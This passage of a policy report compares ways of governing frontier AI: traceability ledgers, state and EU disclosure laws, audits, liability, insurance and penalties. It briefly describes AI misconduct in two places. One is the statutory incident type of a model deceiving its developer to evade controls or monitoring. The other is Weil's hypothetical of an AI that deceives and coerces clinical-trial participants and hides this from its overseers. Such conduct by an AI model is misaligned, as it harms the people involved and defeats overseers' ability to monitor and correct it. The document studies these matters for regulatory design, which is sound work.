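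### Whether traceable people behave better

The last premise is that people take more care when others can trace what they do. iSPIRT says the AI Chain "could incentivise good behaviour", drawing a lesson from Certificate Transparency, the public logs that browsers rely on to deter misconduct by the companies that vouch for websites' identities. The claim is also plausible for the organisations that would use DEPA. A hospital or a bank has a licence and a reputation to lose, and its contracts can set penalties for misusing data. A frontier developer with a large business has similar reasons to be careful.

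DEPA also gives companies a reason to join. A developer that wants hospital data can get it by training in the clean room, and accepts the records in return. This incentive is weaker for a frontier developer that already has enough data from the internet and other sources, and it doesn't exist for someone who has stolen a model or runs a downloaded one on a private computer. iSPIRT concedes that people outside the chain can ignore its guardrails, and the people most likely to cause a deliberate catastrophe have the strongest reason to stay outside.

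A government could require every developer and cloud provider within its reach to participate. This would cover far more activity than a voluntary scheme, but it would also make privacy a much more serious problem, since people could no longer avoid the record by choosing another service.

### Matthan's criticism and iSPIRT's reply

Matthan has written a book in favour of techno-legal regulation. His objection in January 2025 was specifically to the subcommittee's plan to use DEPA's consent artefact to track participants and assign blame, an idea he said "makes my skin crawl".

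He gave two practical reasons why the plan would fail. Consent managers cannot give anyone a unique and permanent identity. They also cannot see the data that passes through their systems, so they could not record what participants were doing with it. Changing this would go against the principle of privacy by design on which the architecture is based.

iSPIRT replied in September 2025 that critics were confusing several systems. Consent artefacts would continue to control access to personal data, while the AI Chain would record activity separately. This largely concedes Matthan's practical point, since the chain would no longer depend on consent managers to do something they cannot do. But it leaves open who would check that an identifier belongs to a real person. iSPIRT points to Aadhaar, India's national identity system, as a model for protecting privacy. Aadhaar covers residents of India,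 and many users of a frontier model live elsewhere.

To protect privacy, iSPIRT proposes giving each user a different identifier for each service. Aadhaar already lets people present a substitute number that they can revoke. It also gives each agency its own token for a person, so two agencies cannot easily combine their files. The receipts would leave out requests and answers, so someone who obtained the ledger could not read anyone's conversations. If a lawful investigation required more, a digital credential could disclose only one relevant fact, such as that a user was over 18.

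These protections would make mass surveillance harder, but they would also make the chain less useful against dangerous misuse. Suppose someone asks three AI services for parts of a recipe for a pathogen. The ledger would show three apparently unrelated users at unremarkable times, with nothing about what they asked. An investigator would need permission to link the identifiers, and the services would need to have kept the conversations somewhere else. The metadata would probably be enough to show which bank ran which version of a mortgage assistant, but rarely enough to catch a person planning an attack.

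iSPIRT admits that powerful people who bypassed the access checks could use tracking data to create a surveillance state. It relies on cryptography to detect and prevent unauthorised access, and on legal limits such as restricted purposes, short retention and penalties for misuse. Cryptography cannot settle who ought to have authority to link the records, though, and a government that grants itself this authority does not need to break in. The Internet Governance Project had a broader doubt about the subcommittee's report, which it thought too confident that technical tools could deal with social and political problems such as bias and misuse. The privacy dispute is a fair example, because much of iSPIRT's answer depends on courts and legislators.

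### Existing law and resilience

Matthan preferred a lighter alternative. He agreed with the subcommittee that India did not need a special AI law, and wanted the government to train regulators and police to recognise harms caused by AI. He also thought India should tolerate more risk than richer countries, because AI might be the only quick way to bring services to people who lack them.

He supported the subcommittee's proposal for incident reports meant mainly to prevent the next harm, not to find fault. A liability chain, by contrast, gives a company a reason to record as little as the rules allow, because it expects others to use its records against it. A company has less to hide if it can report a mistake without punishment. A country could have both systems, but the law would need to keep them apart, perhaps by barring prosecutors from using a voluntary report as evidence. That protection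 would disadvantage injured customers if the report contained the best account of what went wrong.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more general case against licensing in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change society over decades, as organisations learn to use it. They treat licences to build or distribute powerful models as a form of nonproliferation, like export controls. They doubt that governments can enforce such limits for long, because the knowledge needed to build models is widespread and the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling. They also worry that restricting AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, since a single flaw could affect everyone who depended on the same model.

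Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email often has no information about whether the sender is running an advertising campaign or a fraud, so nobody can determine whether its help is harmful by testing the model alone. The recipient's email provider is better placed to detect the fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor aim more broadly for resilience, which means preparing before harm occurs to limit the damage. They recommend early warning systems, reports of adverse events, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI.

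This programme needs some records, but not a receipt for every use of every model. An adverse-event report begins with a harm that someone has noticed, while the AI Chain would record billions of harmless events in case one mattered later. Narayanan and Kapoor also value open-weight models, which anyone can download, because they spread AI's benefits and reduce dependence on a few suppliers. Someone who runs such a model at home leaves no receipt. A government that required universal logging would therefore have to restrict downloads, which would bring back many of the enforcement problems that Narayanan and Kapoor see in licensing.

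Much depends on whether AI spreads as slowly as they expect. Programming at the leading AI companies has already changed much faster than that. Hospitals and courts will probably move more slowly, because they have stricter rules and face worse consequences from mistakes. But attackers can use AI before hospitals adopt it. Defenders also need more time against some dangers than others. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days of discovering it, while a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. Resilience is therefore a better answer to cyberattacks than to biological weapons.

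## Present law and the positions in between

No law in force in the United States or the European Union requires a frontier developer to obtain approval before releasing a model, or to keep a tamper-evident record of how people use it afterwards. Legislators have mostly chosen disclosure, requiring developers to publish a plan for managing severe risks and to report certain accidents to an authority. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws of this kind, and the EU's AI Act has comparable rules for general-purpose models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published safety plans that extends to bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

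In early December 2026, only the Californian and European rules apply. New York's rules and some of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's duties to publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The federal government may contest these state rules. In December 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

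### Three states and one template

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then convened a group of experts, who set out principles for regulation in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) without endorsing any bill. SB 53 followed in September 2025. An analysis for the California State Assembly called it a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

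The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" (text from the legal database Counsel Stack). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it. The March 2026 amendments removed the prohibition. They also brought the act close to California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York also dropped a requirement for outside audits after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry.

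Illinois restored the audits with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set, in which California supplied the disclosure rules, New York an oversight office and Illinois the auditor. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also groups them together, as laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

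The acts define their scope in nearly identical words. The Californian text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The final New York text, a bill introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026), and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same thresholds. A company that trains a very capable model efficiently enough to stay below 10²⁶ operations has no duties under any of them. California's legislators acknowledged in the act that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

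All three acts address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Anthropic's leaked October draft used the same numbers but replaced "material" with "imminent".

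### What developers publish

A large developer must publish a safety plan, which the acts call a frontier AI framework. It describes how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it protects the weights from theft and how it manages the risks of internal use. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards but must then follow the plan. New York's act, unlike California's, requires the description to be "in detail".

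A developer must also publish a report on each new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must summarize its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outsiders took part. A smaller frontier developer need only supply basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers may publish the report on the day of release, which can leave outsiders no time to read it before customers start using the model.

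The acts apply even to models that the public never sees. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer sends the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risks from internal use. Many release-based rules would require less, but the state gets only the company's summary, without the underlying records.

The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois act to securities law, which requires a company to describe an investment honestly and leaves buyers to decide whether it is any good. The comparison fits how the acts work, but an investor who ignores a prospectus mostly loses their own money, while the victims of an engineered pathogen may never have bought anything from the developer.

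### Which accidents count, and how fast a developer must report them

A developer must report a "critical safety incident", and the acts recognise four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
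- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under this definition, deception by a model is the only incident a developer must report before anyone has been hurt. If a thief copied the weights of a frontier model, the developer would have no duty to report it until the theft led to an injury. This threshold is strange, since the authorities could do most with an early warning. The mortgage customer's complaint would not qualify either, because the bank is a deployer and the acts put no duties on deployers.

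California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give it 72 hours from when it has good reason to believe one has occurred. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must then tell whichever authority can respond, such as the police. Ordinary reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, or Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general.

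The report can be short, giving only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. None of the acts requires the developer to attach a log or even keep one. Public-records laws don't apply to the reports, so most people will learn of incidents only from anonymous yearly totals, the first of which California must produce from January 2027. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* sets out the power of New York's new office to add reporting duties by regulation, including information about what followed an incident. Using this power is probably the easiest way to get from the present state laws to something like an audit trail, because it needs no new legislation.

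### Fines, and a filing that looks like a licence

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation. New York and Illinois allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Only each state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the acts set no fine for failing to.

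A large developer can also be fined for breaking its own safety plan. This gives the plan legal force, but it encourages developers to word their plans cautiously. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to "consider" outside testing than a promise to carry it out.

New York and Illinois have one rule that resembles certification, though in effect it only registers companies. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file there. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It includes nothing about whether the model is safe, and the section gives officials no grounds for rejecting a model. A developer that never files pays $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

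None of the three acts lets an official stop a release. The acts leave other laws intact, so an attorney general could still look for other grounds to ask a court for an order.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act covers more models. Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU has some duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data and, with exceptions for some open-source models, keeping technical documentation that the European Commission can request. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, whatever the provider's revenue. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations.

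A provider of a systemic-risk model must test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports. If a signatory's model is involved in an incident, the company makes a first report within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. The 5-day deadline covers theft of the model's weights, even if no one has been injured. Signatories also send the Commission a safety report on each model, normally before release, but they don't have to wait for approval.

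The Commission differs from the American states mainly in what it can do next. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate a model itself, require the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. It can also fine a provider 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not approve models before release, but it has the strongest powers of the four authorities once it finds a danger. The Act's separate logging rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, and not to general-purpose models as such.

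| Law | Who has the main duties | What becomes public | Deadline for incident reports | Largest fine | Can anyone stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Developers with a model over 10²⁶ operations and revenue over $500 million | Safety plan; report on each model | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same | Same | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | $1 million, then $3 million | No, but the developer must file a disclosure statement |
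| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 and 2028 | Same | Same, plus a redacted yearly audit | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | $1 million, then $3 million | No, but the developer must file a disclosure statement |
| EU AI Act, in force | Providers of models over 10²⁵ operations, or designated models | Summary of training data | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Not in advance; the Commission can restrict or recall a model |

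### The American voluntary review

The US federal government has no comparable statute, but on 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to give federal officials access to new models for 30 days before public release, according to the Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation*. By 29 July the government was reportedly close to a final version of the scheme. Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model, and whether the scheme was truly voluntary.

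Companies had reason to wonder about that last point, because officials forced the withdrawal of Fable in the same month as the order. A developer that declines a voluntary review has to consider whether officials might force it to withdraw its own model. Until the government publishes a process, the review could delay a model much as certification does, but without giving the company a formal decision to appeal or the public any assurance that anyone has tested the model.

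### Trust but verify

Several groups have proposed arrangements that borrow from both approaches. "Trust but verify" is closest to present law. The phrase comes from the 2025 California report, and the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study of how to implement SB 53 develops the idea. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues start from what they call an evidence dilemma. If legislators act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, society stays exposed to serious risks. They propose a law that produces evidence. It leaves the safeguards to companies, which have most of the expertise, and has officials check the companies' claims.

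Like trail-based accountability, the proposal would let companies release models without permission and learn from what goes wrong. It also borrows from certification the idea that someone outside the company should examine its evidence. The proposal is meant as a step toward further policy. The Carnegie group expects SB 53 to inform later, stronger policies, as Amodei once hoped transparency laws would.

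SB 53's main weakness is that it relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the act gives it no right to inspect a developer, test a model or demand records. A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security. It must keep the unredacted versions for five years, but the act has no procedure for handing them to the state.

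The best independent source may be the company's own staff. California protects employees who work on safety incidents if they report a substantial danger or a breach of the act, and a large developer must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Illinois has similar rules, while New York's amended act has none. A whistleblower can reveal something that the company left out of every document. But whistleblowers take personal risks, and a regulator cannot plan its work around them.

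Singer, Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also think the state will need a response to AI that automates AI research. They leave practical choices to the state, including how detailed a safety plan should be and which incident reports officials should deal with first. Those choices could make SB 53 considerably stronger or leave it as only a way to collect company documents.

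### An examination that cannot block release

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published on 2 June 2026, would require more before release. Developers would have to submit frontier models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body that now works with companies voluntarily. CAISI could not block a model, and if it had not finished testing by a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The blueprint also calls for published safety plans, annual outside audits, and liability for severe harm, with no blanket exemption.

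OpenAI borrows the compulsory examination from certification but relies on consequences after release to make companies take the examination seriously. If CAISI warned a developer about a specific danger and the developer released the model anyway, it would struggle to persuade a court later that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

In its analysis of the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology notes that a review with a deadline binds developers only to the extent that the examiner has the capacity to carry it out. Suppose CAISI has two teams and a thorough evaluation takes one team a month, so it can complete 24 a year. If five developers each release a significantly changed model every month, CAISI will receive 60 a year. It must either let 36 go unexamined or examine many of them badly, and the text of the law would be the same in either case. A developer could also time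 its submission for when the queue was long, and a government could weaken regulation just by cutting CAISI's budget.

The deadline determines whether a staff shortage hurts the developer or the public. Under certification, an overworked examiner delays the developer, which then has a reason to press for more examiners. Under OpenAI's proposal, the developer loses nothing and the public gets less protection. Legislators could reduce this problem by pausing the deadline until CAISI has full access to the model, or by allowing one extension when it finds signs of danger. As long as release is automatic, though, the public's protection will still depend on the agency's staffing.

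The Institute for Security and Technology has further doubts about what CAISI would test. Several of the blueprint's provisions apply to "severe risk", a term it never defines. There is no agreed method for measuring loss of control or AI's progress in improving itself, and OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the methods with the companies it will measure. The institute also warns about definitions of reportable incidents. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later it was still not settled which incidents companies had to report.

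Its main concern is the order of events. The blueprint would have Congress build on the three state laws and then override them, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". Congress can override a state law in a day, but building a testing agency takes years. If Congress overrides the state laws first, developers may face no working law at either level. Illinois's auditors are due to start in 2028, so an early federal law could displace them before they write any reports.

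The institute also questions whether private assessors are the right choice. OpenAI assumes that a new industry of assessors will develop, but there are only about five frontier developers, and government staff might assess them faster and more independently. Relying on government staff would make CAISI's capacity even more important.

### Continuous audit and levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage and many colleagues, proposes that outside auditors examine a frontier AI company as a whole, including its models, computer security, internal use of AI and the way it makes safety decisions. The auditors would interview staff and see confidential material such as training processes and governance records. They would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

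The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels so that readers of an audit know how much the auditor took on trust. At level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly describe a particular system. The paper recommends this level as the baseline for all frontier AI. Level 2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The auditor takes still less on trust at the higher levels, and at level 4 it could rule out deception by the company about anything important.

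The audit would also be continuous. An accurate finding can become misleading within days if the developer changes the model or the software around it. Each finding would therefore state the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold. Auditors would periodically examine slow-moving matters such as safety culture, do an extra review after a new release or a serious incident, and use software to watch for changes in between.

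The proposal takes expert examiners and common standards from certification, and adds the continuing evidence that trail-based accountability depends on. It handles changes after release better than a one-off approval does, and it also covers models that a company uses only internally.

Its main weakness is that levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, as *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges. An auditor at level 1 or 2 can find inconsistencies in what the company shows it, but cannot be sure that the company has shown it everything. This may be enough to catch ordinary mistakes, but not to catch a company that hides a dangerous result, so legislators should not treat a level 2 audit as proof that no such result exists.

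Illinois has adopted a modest version of the idea. From 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company, and its pay cannot depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls, but it mainly checks whether the company has complied with the act and its own safety plan. A company with a weak plan could therefore pass. The company publishes the report with redactions, and the act entitles officials only to a redacted copy.

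Auditors also need to be numerous and independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes accreditation, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. The pool of experts is small now. Of the Carnegie study's 13 authors, one has since joined Anthropic and another the Californian office that receives incident reports, while one of the study's advisers has moved to OpenAI. These moves show how hard it would be to find many qualified auditors with no ties to the industry, though they are not improper and a state agency can hardly acquire expertise without them.

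Even an excellent auditor cannot stop a release unless its findings have legal force or a customer or insurer acts on them. The paper suggests that governments require audits when they buy AI systems and clarify insurers' position on AI risks. It also proposes a body to supervise auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation. That would discipline a careless auditor, but would not by itself stop a developer from going ahead with a release after a damning report.

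## Whether penalties after the fact can deter catastrophic harm

A developer that is free to ignore its auditor will hold back a dangerous model only if it expects to lose more than it gains by releasing it. Economists developed the theory of such decisions for ordinary accidents, such as car crashes and chemical leaks. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Steven Shavell (1983) compared safety rules imposed before an accident with liability imposed afterwards. He found that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. He concluded that liability suits most ordinary accidents, but that serious hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation.

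Shavell wrote about lawsuits, but the same tests apply to fines based on an audit trail. A fine deters only a company that expects the authority to catch it and can afford to pay.

### Shavell's four tests applied to frontier AI

Liability lets each company choose its own precautions. This is an advantage if the company understands the risk better than officials do, and frontier developers usually do know their own models better. Liability also gives companies a reason to look for new safety practices, because they have to pay for whatever harm they cause. Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that regulators can make companies adopt established practices but are poorly placed to make them look for new ones.

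This advantage is probably smaller for frontier AI than for most industries. In Shavell's theory, the regulator is at a disadvantage because it must set one standard for many companies without knowing how dangerous each one is. There are so few frontier developers that a certifier could examine each one and set separate conditions. Officials may also know things that a developer doesn't, such as secret intelligence about groups trying to make biological weapons. Without that information, a developer may underestimate the danger and therefore the penalty it faces.

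Liability does much worse on the ability to pay. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell assumes that a company chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise its total expected cost:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

A company can make an accident less likely by spending more on care. Its financial incentive to do so depends on how likely it is to be sued and how much it would have to pay. That payment is limited to the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller. Once the harm exceeds the assets, a worse disaster costs the company nothing extra. A developer worth $100 billion therefore has no more financial reason to prevent $5 trillion in harm than to prevent $500 billion. An audit trail can make a suit more likely, but it does not increase the assets available to pay for the harm.

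*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurer, considers whether developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Based on their 2025 finances, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, but many start-ups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to ask their investors for more money. Those finances are out of date. In November 2026, Fortune reported from a securities filing that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter alone, though the company still made an operating loss. But $20 billion is small for a catastrophe, and an engineered pandemic could cost many times more than any developer owns.

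Those who cause harm escape lawsuits when the harm is hard to trace or is spread across many people who each lose little. Audit trails are meant to make harm traceable, and they can where every company involved keeps one. They are less useful when the harm follows from a long chain of events. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of a developer that publishes details of its methods, which helps slower rivals catch up and makes the leaders less cautious. No court would hold the first developer responsible for an accident at another developer. Victims may also be unable to collect from a foreign developer with no assets in their country, and many governments are immune from lawsuits.

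Liability costs nothing until someone is hurt, but then it becomes expensive. According to *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008), each dollar that a victim receives costs a dollar or more in legal and other expenses. Accountability through audit trails loses part of this advantage, because companies have to record millions of harmless events as well as the few that matter. Certifying a handful of frontier models a year might well cost less, unless it delayed useful ones for long.

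### Two illustrations

The figures below are invented, and both companies care only about money. In illustration A, a developer is deciding whether to release a frontier model early, which would carry a small chance of catastrophe. In illustration B, a bank is deciding whether to skip some checks on its mortgage assistant.

| | Illustration A: early release | Illustration B: skipped checks |
|---|---|---|
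| Company's gain | $2 billion | $2 million |
| Chance of harm | 1% | 10% |
| Harm if it happens | $500 billion | $50 million |
| Company's assets | $100 billion | More than $50 million |
| Expected harm | $5 billion | $5 million |
| Expected payment, weaker tracing | $0.9 billion (90% traced) | $1 million (20% traced) |
| Expected payment, better tracing | $1.0 billion (100% traced) | $4.5 million (90% traced) |
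| Decision | Releases either way | Skips the checks at 20%, does them at 90% |

In A, the developer can pay at most $100 billion. With a 1 per cent chance of harm and 90 per cent tracing, its expected payment is $0.9 billion, which perfect records would raise to only $1 billion. The release is bad for society because the expected harm is more than twice the gain, but it remains profitable for the developer. Even with perfect tracing, the threat of damages would deter the developer only if it had more than $200 billion in assets.

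In B, the bank can pay in full, so it does the checks once investigators can trace more than 40 per cent of such harms. Courts could make up for poor tracing by raising damages. Shavell's rule is to multiply them by 1/q, where q is the share of harms traced. At 20 per cent tracing, the bank would owe five times the harm, or $250 million. If it had that much, its expected payment would return to $5 million. The rule does not help in A, where the developer cannot pay even the ordinary damages.

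A certifier could refuse to approve the model in A whatever the developer's assets. But it would have to recognise a danger that has only a 1 per cent chance of occurring, and its ability to do so depends on how well tests predict behaviour.

### When rules and liability work better together

In Shavell's model, liability alone is best if companies are sure to be sued for the harm they cause and can pay in full. If liability is somewhat weaker, it should be combined with a minimum safety standard. The standard makes companies that would otherwise do too little meet the minimum, and liability leads the more dangerous ones to exceed it. But if companies are poor enough, or hard enough to trace, liability adds nothing to regulation. Illustration A is close to this last case.

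Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a reason to use both liability and safety regulation even when every injurer can pay and every victim sues. Under the negligence rule, a company pays only if a court decides that it was not careful enough, so it has to guess beforehand how much care the court will require. A company that is fairly sure takes a little extra care to be safe, but one that has almost no idea may take too little, because extra care does little to improve its chances in court. An earlier version of the paper, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), gives genetic engineering as an example of a technology with this much uncertainty. Frontier AI is probably similar, since courts have had little opportunity to decide what careful development involves.

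A minimum standard corrects the problem by making such companies take more care. It should be lower than it would be without liability, because the threat of a lawsuit pushes companies beyond the minimum. But if companies are already too cautious, a standard makes matters worse. In a comment on the paper, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) completed its proof by adding one mild assumption.

This is a good argument for combining a compulsory examination with liability for severe harm, as OpenAI's blueprint does, but not for lenient standards on catastrophic risks. Liability can make up for a low standard only if victims could win a case and collect the money, and the 1987 paper recommends rules alone where no suit could succeed. It suggests that suits may be unable to succeed over harms so new that their consequences are unclear but possibly catastrophic.

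### Damages for near misses

Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer or stop the courts from functioning. Weil proposes making the developer pay punitive damages when a smaller failure reveals the larger risk. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its overseers. The drug injures 100 people, who each suffer $100,000 in harm. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 plaintiffs would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as compensation. In a longer paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil suggests paying part of such awards into an AI safety fund.

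The proposal avoids the insolvency problem because the developer pays while it still has money. It also makes audit trails useful, since a jury would need to know what the system did and how much worse the outcome could have been. But American courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and are reluctant to award a large multiple of the compensation, and the multiple here is 200. Legislators could change both rules.

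A jury would still have to estimate the probability of something that did not happen. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar estimates earlier, before any failure has shown how the system behaves. That is fair, but a certifier can refuse a model because of one dangerous capability without putting a number on the risk. A jury would need a specific probability to set the award, and doubling that probability would double the award.

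The scheme also depends on near misses being fairly common. In illustration A, with perfect tracing, the developer's expected payment falls $1 billion short of its gain. If there is also a 10 per cent chance of a near miss, an award of just over $10 billion would close the gap. At 1 per cent, the award would have to exceed $100 billion, more than the developer has. Weil acknowledges that the scheme fails if developers don't expect warning shots, and that the cheapest way to prevent small failures may not reduce the large risk. For instance, a developer might train a system not to lie to trial participants without making it any more honest when it has a chance to escape control.

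### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if it could afford the insurance or persuade investors to provide enough capital instead. Weil was still arguing for this combination of measures in 2026, according to Harvard's notice of a February talk.

Insurance money alone would not change the developer's decision in illustration A. If the developer bought $20 billion of cover on top of its own assets, at a premium equal to the expected claims, its expected cost would rise from $1.0 billion to $1.2 billion, still well below its gain. The insurer could change the decision by refusing cover or attaching conditions to it. But an insurer that can prevent a release is a private certifier, and needs tests as good as any other certifier's.

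Ordinary insurance policies would not help much either, because they almost always exclude losses from war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout therefore proposes a narrow mandate that would require the few major developers to insure against catastrophes through a specialised insurer, ideally one they owned jointly. No developer could use an insurer that it owned alone.

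However, Trout does not think a shortage of assets is the main problem. Developers believe they are competing for an enormous prize, and Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash. If so, penalties may fail to deter a developer that could afford to pay them.

### Fines for missing records and personal liability

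An authority can fine a company for missing records without having to trace a harm. Financial regulators already fine banks for failing to file reports. In illustration B, if a bank secretly kept no trail, the chance of tracing a harm to it would fall back to 20 per cent, and it would expect to make $1 million by skipping the checks. If inspectors discovered half of all missing trails, a fine of more than $2 million would remove that profit. In illustration A, such a fine would not deter the release, because the developer can keep perfect records and still profit from it.

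A charge on risky releases would deter more than a penalty after harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It makes deploying without a safety certificate costly, whether or not harm follows. The developer cannot tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable, so the cost discourages both kinds. According to the paper, this should reduce the danger without ending the race. In illustration A, with perfect tracing, a charge of just over $1 billion at release would be enough. But someone has to issue the certificates, so the charge is a way of enforcing certification.

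Shavell's remedies for insolvency include criminal liability and vicarious liability, which makes a party with control over the injurer pay. That party might be a rich parent company or investor. Executives can face criminal liability even when the company is bankrupt, and an audit trail that names whoever approved a release helps prosecutors identify whom to investigate. Prosecutors would usually still have to prove that the executive knew of the danger or recklessly ignored it, which is difficult if no test revealed the danger. An executive who hopes to beat competitors may also accept a small chance of prison.

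Personal liability would probably work better against lying to an auditor or deleting logs, since those offences are easier to prove and come before any disaster. But, like India's proposed liability chain, it would encourage people to record as little as possible.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Even if every developer could pay, penalties could not reverse a catastrophe. Suppose the developer in illustration A had $1 trillion. With perfect tracing, it would expect to pay $5 billion and would not release the model. But if it wrongly put the risk at 0.1 per cent, it would expect to pay only $0.5 billion and would go ahead. A court could later order full payment, but this would not bring back anyone who had died. Developers also could not correct their estimates by learning from repeated catastrophes, as companies do from ordinary accidents.

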